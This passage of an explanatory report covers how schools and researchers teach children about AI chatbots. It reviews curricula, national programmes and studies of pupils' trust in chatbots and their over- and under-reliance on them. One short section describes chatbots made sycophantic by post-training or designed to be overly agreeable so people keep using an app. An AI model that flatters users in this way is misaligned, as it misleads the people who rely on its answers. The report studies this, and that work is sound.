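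An adult can tell a twelve-year-old more about the uncertainty: "Most experts think chatbots like this one don't feel anything, but nobody can check for certain. What it says about itself doesn't tell us, because people trained it to talk that way." This also applies when a chatbot denies having feelings. Once the law requires operators to stop chatbots from claiming emotions, "I don't have feelings" will partly reflect that law and the company's training, so the child can't settle the question by asking the chatbot.

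Some children will like the comparison with acting. Imperial College London's *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots* describes Professor Murray Shanahan's suggestion that people think of a chatbot as an actor playing a character. A child knows that an actor who says "I love you" in a film isn't talking to her. But an actor also has feelings of her own, so the child might imagine that someone behind the chatbot secretly likes her or is bored by her. Shanahan recommends switching between metaphors instead of relying on one, so an adult can add that the chatbot is more like a character with no actor that we know of.

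If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right that reminders do more harm in emotional conversations, the timing matters as much as the words, and a scheduled on-screen notice can appear while a child is crying. A child who asks over breakfast whether a chatbot has feelings is probably curious, but one who asks in tears, after telling the chatbot about a fight with her best friend, needs someone to hear about the fight first. The adult can then say that a chatbot can help her think of what to write to her friend but can't come over and sit with her.

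## What school curricula teach at each age

Schools have to decide in advance what to teach about AI and in which year, while a parent can wait until a child asks whether a chatbot has feelings. Some guidance for schools comes as ready-made courses, and some as frameworks, which list what pupils should know and leave the lessons largely to teachers. The main frameworks and courses all describe AI systems as learning from data, but they differ on how early to explain that learning. Some of the most detailed material still describes programs that sort pictures, although the programs that now answer pupils' questions are chatbots.

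### The main frameworks and courses

AI4K12, an American initiative initially funded by the National Science Foundation, organises AI teaching around five "big ideas". GovTech's *Advisory Group Promotes 5 Big Ideas in AI for K-12 Schools* lists them: perception through sensors, representation and reasoning, learning from data, natural interaction with people, and effects on society. AI4K12 has a chart for each idea, divided into four grade bands: kindergarten to grade 2 (ages 5 to 8), grades 3 to 5 (8 to 11), grades 6 to 8 (11 to 14) and grades 9 to 12 (14 to 18). According to AI4K12's *Gradeband Progression Charts*, all five charts are still drafts open for comment.

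The newest international framework is the AILit Framework, from the OECD and the European Commission. They published a draft in May 2025 and the final version on 18 June 2026, after more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented (Rowe, 2026, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*). The final version has 19 competences, each with basic, intermediate and advanced levels.

These levels don't correspond to ages. The German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (OECD / European Union, 2026), explains that pupils start with different knowledge and experience of AI, so teachers should begin at the point their class has reached. That makes sense for a 14-year-old who has never had a lesson on AI, but it is less helpful to someone teaching six-year-olds, because "basic" lessons vary widely in difficulty. In one, pupils sort everyday products in a game of "AI or Not". In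 another, they review model cards, technical summaries of a system's training data, uses and limits that few six-year-olds could read.

UNESCO's 2024 competency framework for students isn't organised by age either. It has 12 competencies, one for each combination of four themes (a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and system design) and three levels (understand, apply and create).

Experience AI, a course by the Raspberry Pi Foundation and the AI company Google DeepMind, is for pupils aged 11 to 14. MIT's Day of AI, which began in 2022, offers free lessons for primary and secondary pupils that a school can fit into a single day. This makes it easy to arrange, but one day doesn't allow for what Bruner recommended, which is that pupils return to an idea in later years and study it in more depth.

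### Four levels of explanation

Jane Waite of the Raspberry Pi Foundation helped to develop SEAME, a scheme for distinguishing between kinds of AI lessons, such as one on whether face recognition is fair and one on how a neural network works. The name stands for its four levels: social and ethical, application, model and engine.

Waite's *Three research themes for teaching about AI in classrooms* shows how face recognition can be taught at all four levels. At the social and ethical level, a class discusses what happens to people with darker skin when a system recognises them less accurately. At the application level, pupils find out which products use the technology, such as phone locks and passport gates. At the model level, they train a simple emotion detector and look at how the data affect it. At the engine level, older pupils read about the technical details and make posters explaining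 them.

The table applies the scheme to AI4K12's chart on learning and to the basic lessons in the AILit Framework. Assigning lessons to levels is partly a matter of judgement, and some lessons span two levels.

| Level | Earliest example in AI4K12's learning chart | A basic lesson in the AILit Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical | A hiring program that learned to disfavour women (ages 8–11) | Discuss whether AI pictures in an artist's style are fair to the artist |
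| Application | None | Play "AI or Not" |
| Model | Train a computer to recognise hand gestures (ages 5–8) | Choose the data for a machine that sorts recycling |
| Engine | Work out the output of an artificial neuron (ages 8–11) | None |

A five-year-old following AI4K12's learning chart therefore starts at the model level, by training something. Applications and social effects fall mainly under AI4K12's other big ideas. The AILit Framework starts with applications, since its first competence is recognising where AI is present. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Foundations of AI (11-14)*, the original Experience AI unit, also starts there, covering uses of AI in its first lesson and learning from data in its second.

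Primary school curricula can include the engine level because the arithmetic is easy. AI4K12 has 8- to 11-year-olds work with a neuron that multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. Suppose an output of 1 means "take an umbrella". One input is 1 if it is raining, the other is 1 if the child is walking, both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5. Rain and walking together give 2, so the neuron outputs 1. Rain alone gives 1, which is below the threshold, so the neuron outputs 0. If the child changes both weights to 2, the rule changes and either input alone is enough to produce a 1.

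A child who has done this has seen a rule stored as numbers rather than as sentences, which is a good reason not to picture a chatbot as a database. It won't help her guess whether a chatbot is right about a fact such as the width of Phobos. The model level is more useful for that, because it connects a system's mistakes to the examples it learned from.

The AILit Framework comes closest to describing a model's internal workings when it mentions "weights and biases". In a neural network, a bias is a number added to a neuron's total. The German edition translates "biases" as *Verzerrungen*, the word it also uses for social prejudice, so a teacher reading that edition could easily think the mathematical term refers to unfairness.

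Waite stresses that SEAME doesn't set a teaching order and that more research is needed on how best to use it. There is no evidence yet that starting at a particular level helps pupils judge chatbots better.

### "Computers can learn from data", from 5 to 18

AI4K12's learning chart, *Draft Big Idea 3* (2020), shows how one simplification changes as pupils get older. The last column of the table gives, for each stage, a mistake about chatbots that a pupil could still make. These mistakes are inferred, because nobody has tested whether the wording leads children to make them.

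| Ages | What pupils learn | What this adds | A mistake still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | Computers can learn from examples | Nobody has to write out every rule | "It learns from whatever I tell it" |
| 8–11 | They learn from labelled examples, or by trial and error | Results on new examples may be poor, and more training may help | "Somebody checked every example" |
| 11–14 | Training changes the model, but using it doesn't | A correction to the first mistake | "It can only do one narrow job" |
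| 14–18 | Training adjusts numbers in a mathematical model, and a separate test measures the result | A way to measure errors | "A high score means I can trust any answer" |

Even the youngest pupils learn one reason computers make mistakes. In one example, the healthy foods are broccoli, green beans, peas and spinach, and the unhealthy ones are doughnuts, cake and candy bars. The teacher asks how a computer trained on these examples will class green gummy bears. If it can use only colour, it will class them as healthy. A six-year-old can see both that this is wrong and why, which she can't do with most chatbot errors.

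Pupils aged 8 to 11 train a program to recognise something, such as cats, and test it on new pictures. They learn that if the program does badly, more training may improve it. This is reasonable advice for image recognition, but pupils who apply it to chatbots could come to believe that enough data would end hallucinations, as some of the engineering students also seemed to believe.

The most valuable correction comes at 11 to 14, when pupils learn that using a trained model "does not change it". A pupil who remembers this won't expect that correcting a chatbot about Mars will change what it tells her friend the next day. Children use chatbots well before 11, though, and the idea is no harder to understand than the artificial neuron. A teacher could introduce it to 8-year-olds by having them train the cat detector, show it a dog twenty times without pressing the training button, and check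 that the detector hasn't changed.

The AILit Framework is less clear about whether conversations train a chatbot. It puts "learn" in quotation marks and explains that machines infer how to respond from patterns in their training data "and new information they receive". A chatbot does use new information within a conversation, but a pupil could take this to mean that every conversation trains it. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, which advises against the phrase "AI learns", avoids this ambiguity by saying that developers do the training.

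For 14- to 18-year-olds, AI4K12 adds a test set, meaning examples kept out of training. Pupils calculate the percentage of these examples that the model gets right. This is a sound way to measure reliability, though a class testing a chatbot should score well-known and obscure facts separately.

None of the four stages covers where a language model gets its labels. In the cat lesson, a person decides that a picture shows a cat, and under the chart, 11- to 14-year-olds learn that labelling data usually takes human expertise. In pre-training, the label is the next word in the text, so in a story where Mars has three moons, "three" counts as correct. A pupil who knows only about labelled pictures might reasonably assume that somebody checked the text, and trust the chatbot too much. One extra sentence would correct this: "With a chatbot, the next word is the label, even when the sentence is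 wrong."

### Rules before data

Many children learn about rule-following programs years before they learn about training. Since 2014, schools in England have had to teach pupils from age 5 about algorithms and that programs follow "precise and unambiguous instructions". In the United States, the newest standards from the Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA), a professional body, have kindergarten pupils create a sequence of commands and first graders turn one into code (*AI in the Foundational Standards*, 2026). This is sound teaching about ordinary programs, but some of the Scottish pupils who had written instructions for a jam sandwich later explained Alexa as following instructions in the same way.

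Waite wants pupils to form two mental models, one for rule-based systems and one for "data-driven" systems. Experience AI compares two ways of making a computer play noughts and crosses. In the first, a pupil writes the rules: start in a corner, take the opposite corner if it is free, complete a line whenever possible. In the second, developers train a model to play using a large amount of data, and nobody writes the strategy down. Waite knows of no research on whether to teach rules first, data first or both together.

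One basic AILit lesson covers both following rules and learning from data in a single activity. A pupil pretends to be a robot and sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed criteria until one picture fits none of them. Pupils then consider how data, such as a survey of the class, could improve the sorting. The activity can show them why someone would want a system that learns.

The contrast between rule-based and data-driven programs is easy to overstate. Waite, in *Early research themes for teaching about AI*, says that a rule-based program gives the same output for the same input, while a data-driven one is very likely to give a different output. That is often true of a chatbot, but a trained cat detector will normally give the same picture the same label every time, which will puzzle a pupil who thinks learning from data makes a machine unpredictable. Chatbot answers vary mainly because the software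 picks at random from the likely tokens, like rolling the die in the breakfast game.

AI dětem's *Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Primary and Secondary Schools*, a Czech curriculum based on the Five Big Ideas, criticises those ideas for not emphasising data or clearly separating algorithms from machine learning. The criticism is fair to the five one-line ideas but too harsh on the learning chart, which opens by explaining that machine learning doesn't require people to program each behaviour and has a whole strand on datasets.

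### From sorting pictures to writing answers

The learning chart is still version 0.1 from November 2020, and parts of it are outdated. It teaches 11- to 14-year-olds that computers "only solve narrowly defined problems", but one chatbot can now translate a letter, explain photosynthesis and write a program. It teaches the oldest pupils that recurrent networks, which process text in order and carry information forward, are the kind used for language. This was already outdated in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model built on a newer design called the transformer.

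CSTA and AI4K12's *AI Learning Priorities for All K-12 Students* concludes that rapid advances in AI require changes in what schools teach. CSTA's *Artificial Intelligence Design Brief* (2026) now recommends that middle-school pupils use generative AI to help them program. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI resources* labels the original six-lesson unit "legacy" and offers two newer modules and a separate lesson on language models.

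The table compares how three of these materials treat the things a pupil most needs to know about chatbots.

| Topic | AI4K12's learning chart (2020) | AILit Framework (2026) | Experience AI's language-model lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Absent | Included | The subject of the lesson |
| False answers | Errors in sorting and prediction | Hallucinations, with practice in checking | Why answers are "not always trustworthy" |
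| Post-training | Trial and error with rewards, but in games | Rewards in general | Not in the lesson outline |
| Web search | Absent | A separate tool for research | Search engines compared with chatbots |

The AILit Framework has the best exercise on hallucination. Pupils plan a tourist's visit to their own town using AI-generated restaurant recommendations from the teacher. They check other sources to find out whether each recommendation is accurate, outdated or invented, then decide from their own experience whether a visitor would like the place. Like the children who spotted ChatGPT's errors about Pokémon, they are judging something they know well. The competence is also well worded, because it asks pupils to decide whether to accept, revise or reject an answer. If the teacher includes plenty of real, open restaurants, pupils will also practise accepting good answers.

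One basic AILit lesson has pupils match tools to tasks, with "AI for summarising, search engines for research" as the example. But many chatbots now search the web, and search engines show AI-written answers, so a pupil who follows this rule may unknowingly check a chatbot's claim against another language model's summary. The comparison in the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Large language models (LLMs) (11-14)* could mislead pupils in the same way. With either tool, pupils can check an answer by opening the page behind it.

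Post-training is the largest gap, although one of its main ideas has been in AI4K12's chart since 2020. In that chart, 8- to 11-year-olds learn that a computer can improve by trial and error if it gets a signal, such as points in a game, for whether its actions led to good or bad results. A teacher would only have to add that chatbots get points for answers that people like or that turn out to be correct. Doan's proposal to leave post-training until middle or high school therefore looks too cautious.

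Without that link, pupils may misunderstand why chatbots agree with them. In an advanced AILit lesson, pupils consider how "overly-agreeable responses" might be designed to keep people using an app. This is a fair question about a company's motives, but post-training can also make a chatbot sycophantic even if nobody intended it.

The AILit Framework also teaches that AI lacks "emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality" and only simulates them, a claim that will look less accurate over time. The claim about originality is hard to reconcile with Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. The word "context" is confusing because a language model does use the conversation so far, though not what a pupil's teacher said about the homework unless the pupil mentions it. A pupil who takes the list literally could reject a good explanation because she thinks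 a machine can't produce one.

### What countries do

The starting ages of national programmes are hard to compare because the programmes' purposes differ so much. Schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since September 2025, starting in primary school at about age 6. China's national guidance from May 2025 bars primary pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own. It allows lower-secondary pupils to explore how these tools produce their answers and upper-secondary pupils to study the technical principles in more depth.

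Estonia started with older pupils. Its AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11, mostly aged 16 and 17. It gives them AI tools to learn with and trains their teachers. Unlike Chinese six-year-olds, who are taught about AI but may not use it alone, these pupils learn about it mainly by using it.

The United States has no national curriculum. A presidential order of April 2025 promoted AI education and set up a national competition for pupils, but states and school districts decide what to teach. Colorado Education Initiative's *Future-Ready Colorado* (2025), for example, sets out a progression from kindergarten to grade 12 based on the state's computer science standards. CSTA's standards are recommendations that states can adopt or adapt. In CSTA's *Prioritized Foundational K-12 AI Learning Outcomes* (2025), younger pupils explore how some jobs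 use or create AI, and older ones first identify and then evaluate AI's effects on different communities. This progression is social and ethical, and pupils could complete it without learning why a chatbot names a book that does not exist.

International frameworks also reach classrooms through national ones. Lebanon's centre for educational research (CRDP) used UNESCO's competencies as a basis for the foundational and advanced goals in its *AI Competency Framework* (2025).

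Whatever a country's curriculum says, teachers have to understand the subject before they can teach it. In a 2024 OECD survey, nearly 40% of teachers had received training on AI, according to the German edition of the OECD / European Union report. Some of that training may have covered how to use AI to plan lessons, which wouldn't prepare a teacher to explain hallucinations.

### Whether anyone checks what pupils learn

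In 2029, PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will assess media and AI literacy for the first time, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The assessment is meant to measure how well pupils can critically navigate media that AI increasingly shapes. The AILit Framework contributes to the assessment, but the test has its own, broader framework, which also covers pupils' use of digital media.

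The tasks need to include correct AI answers as well as false ones to show whether pupils can tell them apart. If every AI answer were false, Ben, who rejected half of all answers, would score higher than Ana, who accepted them all, even though he was no better at telling right from wrong. A pupil who rejected every answer would get full marks. PISA also compares countries at a single point in time, so a high score in Estonia wouldn't prove that AI Leap caused it.

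Frameworks for teaching AI literacy have multiplied much faster than evidence about their effects. Digital Promise's *AI Literacy Insights and Opportunities* draws on 33 frameworks and related resources published between 2019 and 2026. In 2023, Jiahong Su, Davy Ng and Samuel Chu reviewed research on AI literacy in early childhood and found only 16 studies. Even studies that test pupils may only test whether they can define machine learning or recognise products that use it. A child who can do both may still believe that a book invented by a language model is real.

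Waite reports early signs that many AI literacy resources don't state objectives, specify an age group or cover assessment. Without a clear statement of what pupils should be able to do after a lesson, a teacher would have trouble knowing whether it had worked.

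## What lessons change in pupils' trust and reliance

Teachers can tell whether an AI lesson worked only if someone checks how pupils treat a machine afterwards. A few research teams have done this. Most asked pupils how much they trusted the machine, and fewer recorded which of its answers or suggestions pupils accepted.

### Programming Alexa

A child who has programmed a voice assistant will probably be less impressed by it. Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng (2021), in *Alexa, Can I Program You?*, tested this in online workshops with 47 students aged 11 to 18, from schools with many low-income families. The students programmed Alexa for two and a half hours a day over five days by joining blocks of code on a screen. They made it return greetings, multiply numbers and read text aloud, and then built their own projects, including a "Meme Maker".

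Once the students knew how Alexa worked, they rated it more intelligent (an average of 6.0 out of 7, up from 5.6) and felt closer to it (3.5, up from 3.0). Van Brummelen and colleagues had predicted the opposite in both cases. The rating for trustworthiness, 5.3 at the start, did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the students may have discovered that Alexa was more complicated than they had thought, and may have felt closer to it because it now depended on their code. The study had no comparison group, so a week of talking to Alexa without programming it might have had the same effect.

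In a second set of workshops, Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Affects Trust*, taught children and parents from eight countries to program Alexa to answer questions about carbon footprints, and asked them why their trust had changed. Of the 46 people who completed the first survey, 27 were children, with an average age of about 14. In about a quarter of the written answers, participants said that the programming had changed their trust, most often because they had learned where the assistant's information came from. Others mentioned how people program it. Both are better reasons than friendliness, which was closely associated with trustworthiness in the 2021 ratings.

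It is harder to tell whether the change was good. After the programming session, participants who had never learned about AI thought voice assistants were right more often than they had thought before it. This could have been an improvement or a mistake, because Van Brummelen and colleagues did not define how much trust would have been appropriate. The companion paper, *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues, 2022), found that participants trusted voice assistants more than friends or parents to give correct information. That finding is equally hard to judge, though such trust may be sensible for factual questions like the capital of Mongolia.

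These workshops are now mainly of historical interest, because Alexa mostly did not use a language model then and the students wrote its replies themselves.

### Building chatbots that give wrong answers

Children can now build their own chatbots on a language model. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, from September 2026, covers 119 chatbots made by 115 learners. The learners described each chatbot's purpose and personality, wrote its rules, and set sliders to low (1), medium (2) or high (3). The confidence slider changed only how sure the chatbot sounded. At the low setting it might begin "I'm not sure, but…", and at the high setting "The answer is…". The transparency slider controlled how openly the chatbot explained its limits and sources.

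| Ages | Learners | Lessons | Average confidence setting | Average transparency setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 76 | Summer school, an hour a day for 13 days | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10–13 | 24 | Two-day summer camp | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14–18 | 15 | Five online sessions over six weeks | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The youngest group is apparently the same 76 children who designed talking toys in Xiao and colleagues' study. Both younger groups made their chatbots sound significantly more confident than the 14- to 18-year-olds did, and the 14- to 18-year-olds chose more transparency. Age may not be the reason, because the groups also had different lessons, teachers and amounts of time. A teenager with six weeks to think about a chatbot may set it up more carefully than one with two days.

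A child can choose a high confidence setting and still know that sounding sure is different from being right. The 10- to 13-year-olds designed ten of their 34 hobby chatbots to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil who built such a chatbot turned its confidence up because it had to seem sure "even if they're not". The same pupil gave a schoolwork chatbot only medium confidence so that it would accept corrections. But joke chatbots can't explain the whole age difference, because the 10- to 13-year-olds also chose more confidence than the older group for their academic chatbots (2.69 versus 2.13).

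Some pupils who had built a chatbot to give wrong answers still called it trustworthy because it worked as intended. In the youngest group, one child reportedly couldn't trust a chatbot based on a story character because the character had eaten a whole picnic. The child was judging the chatbot by the character's manners rather than the accuracy of its answers.

The software also had a feature that gave pupils wrong answers to find. Each time a pupil sent a message, a separate model graded the pupil's chatbot design on its clarity, its coherence and how specific its rules were. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be factually wrong but still fluent. Pupils couldn't turn this feature off, and nothing on the screen showed that it existed. The wrong answers stopped once the design had no low grades.

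This guaranteed that pupils would meet some convincing mistakes, which they might otherwise have missed in a short course. But it also linked mistakes to careless instructions much more closely than real chatbots do. One pupil noticed that the chatbot was hallucinating a lot, added a rule telling it always to double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot". The rule may have worked only because a longer, more specific set of rules earned a better grade and switched the rewriting off. A pupil who learns from this that clear instructions prevent false answers will be too ready to believe a chatbot when it invents a book title in reply to a clear question.

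Xiao and colleagues describe a simpler alternative for the youngest children, using toys with a setting that let instructors insert factual errors into the replies. In the lesson, children checked the toys' replies against what they had been reading. A seven-year-old can do this because the correct answer is on the page in front of her. She also confirms right answers as well as catching wrong ones.

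In surveys before and after the course, the two older groups reported understanding AI and hallucinations better afterwards and feeling more able to build a trustworthy chatbot. The study had no comparison group and did not count how many right and wrong answers pupils accepted. The researchers propose measuring factual accuracy separately and logging when children accept, question or check a reply.

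### Eight puzzles and a four-minute text

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured both kinds of error. In October 2024, 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19 solved eight mathematical puzzles online. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a solution from ChatGPT, using GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen the puzzles so that four solutions were right and four were wrong. Students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they refused it, they picked from four others.

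Before the puzzles, 17 students read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other 19 read the same introduction and then a lesson, which together took them a little over four minutes. The lesson explained next-word prediction with the sentence "The dog is ___" and described ChatGPT as a large statistical model that doesn't think as people do. It covered how to write a good prompt, showed screenshots of invented facts, faulty reasoning and biased answers, and warned that ChatGPT sounds sure when it is wrong. It ended with advice to ask more than once, request the reasoning and check facts elsewhere.

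| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The difference in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the difference in under-reliance was. The students who read the lesson rejected nearly twice as many correct solutions without clearly getting better at avoiding wrong ones.

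Some of the wrong solutions contained obvious mistakes. In one puzzle, a faulty scale weighs five objects in pairs, and the student has to find the heaviest. ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 students accepted the answer.

Students who rejected a wrong solution also usually failed to find the right one. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong solution 69 times and then chose the correct answer in only 22 of those cases (32%), not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Lessons that teach pupils to doubt an answer therefore also need to give them some way of finding out what is true.

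The students who read the lesson rated their gains in understanding how ChatGPT works, and how to use it wisely, more highly than the other group did. Both groups reported similar gains in understanding its limitations, perhaps because the students already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes. This study is one of the few direct tests of how the next-word explanation affects pupils' decisions, and knowing more about the mechanism did not make them better judges of ChatGPT's answers. The lesson left out post-training, so a student could reasonably have concluded that a machine for continuing sentences was unsuited to solving puzzles, but nobody tested whether students reasoned that way.

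In Puppart and Aru's study, students who took longer over solutions rejected more of them, whether the solutions were right or wrong. Puppart and Aru connect over-reliance with hasty thinking because of the result for wrong solutions. But since slower students also rejected more right solutions, telling students to "take your time" may not be enough to help them choose which answers to reject.

### Telling doubt from discrimination

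A lesson may make pupils less willing to accept any answer, or it may make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. Here, a "hit" means accepting a right answer, and a "false alarm" means accepting a wrong one, so the hit rate is 100% minus under-reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals over-reliance.

The measure of discrimination is called *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

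*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 16% into −1. A pupil who accepts right and wrong answers equally often gets a *d′* of 0, however trusting or suspicious she is.

The three invented pupils each judged 100 answers. Ben accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so his *d′* is 0 − 0 = 0. Chloe accepted 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so hers is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. Ana accepted every answer, so she did no better than Ben at telling right answers from wrong ones. The formula doesn't work directly for her scores because *z* is infinite at 100%, so researchers adjust such extreme scores slightly.

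The same calculation can be applied to the Estonian averages.

| | Hit rate | *z* | False-alarm rate | *z* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 80.9% | 0.874 | 55.9% | 0.148 | 0.73 |
| Introduction and lesson | 63.2% | 0.336 | 48.7% | −0.033 | 0.37 |

On these figures, students in both groups were weak at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and this ability was about half as strong in the group that read the lesson. The lesson seems to have made students more doubtful of solutions in general without helping them judge which were right, since they accepted fewer of both kinds, and acceptance fell more for the right ones.

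Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains their result, because aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. According to the formula, if the lesson had made students more suspicious but left their *d′* at 0.73, the rise in rejected right solutions would have come with a fall in accepted wrong ones to about 35%. The actual figure was 49%, so over-reliance fell a little, but by much less than aversion alone would have caused.

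These values of *d′* are illustrative. Puppart and Aru did not report them, and a proper analysis would calculate one for each student and then compare the groups. With four right and four wrong solutions per student, even those values would be rough. The study was also very small, and given how widely the students' scores varied, the lesson could have lowered over-reliance by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13. The researchers also excluded five students for reading the lesson in under 30 seconds, which could have made the two groups less comparable.

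The experiment may overstate how much under-reliance the lesson caused. Students saw a screenshot and could not ask ChatGPT anything, so most of the lesson's advice was no use to them. The lesson also ended by reminding them that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for thinking". Some may have refused a solution because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves, not because they thought the solution was wrong. If they then reached ChatGPT's answer on their own, they could not select it, because the researchers had removed it from the options.

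Suppose a better chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. At the acceptance rates of the group that read only the introduction, a student would accept about 73 right answers and 5.6 wrong ones. At the rates of the group that read the lesson, she would accept about 57 right answers and 4.9 wrong ones. She would therefore reject about 16 more right answers but less than one more wrong one. Real students would probably adjust to a more reliable chatbot, but the example shows why a warning that does little harm when half the answers are wrong can be harmful when few of them are.

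### Two hours of practice

A longer lesson had more encouraging results with younger pupils. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school, 76 who had attended a two-hour workshop and 40 who had not.

In the workshop, pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong. They discussed problems in sample answers as a class, then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer. They then tried the prompt on a chatbot, judged the reply, and improved the prompt or asked another question if necessary. None of the practice tasks came from the test's science exercises.

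Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science exercises with a chatbot. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts included the details the chatbot needed, and three left out something important, but the researchers did not tell the pupils this. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's reply, asked further questions if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

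| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The differences for poor prompts, follow-up questions and final scores were statistically significant, but the small difference for good prompts was not. Trained pupils' judgements of whether a reply was correct also depended more on whether the prompt was good or poor.

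The increase in follow-up questions may be the most useful change. Even after the workshop, pupils accepted about half of the poor prompts, but a pupil who sees that the reply is too vague can still ask for what is missing. Trained pupils who asked more follow-up questions tended to write better final answers, while the researchers found no such link in the untrained group. The workshop may therefore have helped pupils ask better questions as well as more of them, but the researchers couldn't check this because they didn't collect the conversations.

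Untrained pupils scored about four points lower, out of 20, when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one, while trained pupils had no such loss. Telling pupils to "always write it in your own words" could therefore make their results worse if they don't know which details to keep.

Clerc and colleagues calculated *d′* for each pupil, counting an accepted good prompt as a hit and an accepted poor prompt as a false alarm. The average was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. So there is stronger evidence that trained pupils did something about poor prompts than that they were better at recognising them. If we apply the shortcut used above for the Estonian students to the French group averages, we get 0.62 and 0.38. Both are somewhat too high, but the gap between them is almost the same as the gap between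 the averages calculated pupil by pupil.

The study has several limits. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were less keen on school, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective. The test came only two days after the workshop, so it couldn't show whether the effects last. Neither the workshop nor the test covered checking facts against other sources, which pupils need to do because a chatbot can invent things even when the prompt is good.

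Like the trust surveys, the questionnaires in this study predicted behaviour poorly. Pupils' answers about how well they knew ChatGPT, how reliable it was and how useful they found it had almost no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the exercises. A teacher who ends an AI lesson by asking pupils how confident they feel will probably learn little about how they will treat the next answer a chatbot gives them.

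### Why the two lessons had different effects

The lessons shared much of their content, including an explanation of how a language model produces text, a warning that fluent answers can be wrong and advice about prompts. But the Estonian lesson reduced acceptance of good material more than bad, by 17.7 percentage points compared with 7.2. The French workshop did the opposite, reducing acceptance of bad material by 15.2 points and good material by 4.8.

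The obvious explanation is that the French pupils practised. They spent much of two hours predicting, testing and correcting, while the Estonian students read for about four minutes. Practice also gave the French pupils feedback, because they could see whether a prompt they had expected to work did.

The lessons also differed in whether they gave pupils something specific to check. The French pupils learned to ask whether a prompt contained what the task required, which they could do before seeing any answer. The Estonian lesson warned that ChatGPT can fail at mathematics and logic, but all eight puzzles involved mathematics or logic, so the warning did not help students tell the four right solutions from the four wrong ones. The lesson also described ChatGPT's mistakes as unpredictable, so students who believed it had reason to doubt every solution but no guidance on which ones to reject.

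The studies also differed in what pupils could do when they doubted a reply. French pupils could ask another question, while Estonian students had to either accept the reply or refuse it and solve a difficult puzzle alone. Orticio and colleagues' zorpie experiments were closer to the French test, because suspicious children could check more of the aliens before deciding.

We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered, because the pupils differed in age, country and subject, and the studies measured different decisions. A pupil can accept a poor prompt and still notice that the answer it produces is bad. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to give similar pupils either a text with a general warning, a text with a specific sign to look for, or practice in using that sign. All the pupils would then judge the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

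### Urging people to be sceptical

Experiments with adults have tested a plain instruction to be sceptical. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments in which 131 people sorted images. In two, participants sorted coloured shapes into two types according to a rule they had to work out. In the other two, they decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone and later again with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made up the advice to control how often it was wrong.

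Before the second session, one group heard that the system was very good but might make some errors, and that they should use its advice. The other group also heard that people can often sense such errors, and that its members should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the system. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

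The call for caution made almost no difference. Participants who heard it followed wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 46% in the other group, and right advice 85% of the time, compared with 86%. Peters and Scharlau also used *d′* to measure how well participants sorted the images. Advice raised *d′* by 0.85 in the cautioned group and 0.89 in the other. The cautioned group benefited slightly less from right advice, and any protection from wrong advice was too small to be sure of.

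Participants noticed when the advice got worse and reported less trust and more distrust. These ratings did not recover when the advice improved. Their performance recovered, though, which suggests that they were using the advice much as before.

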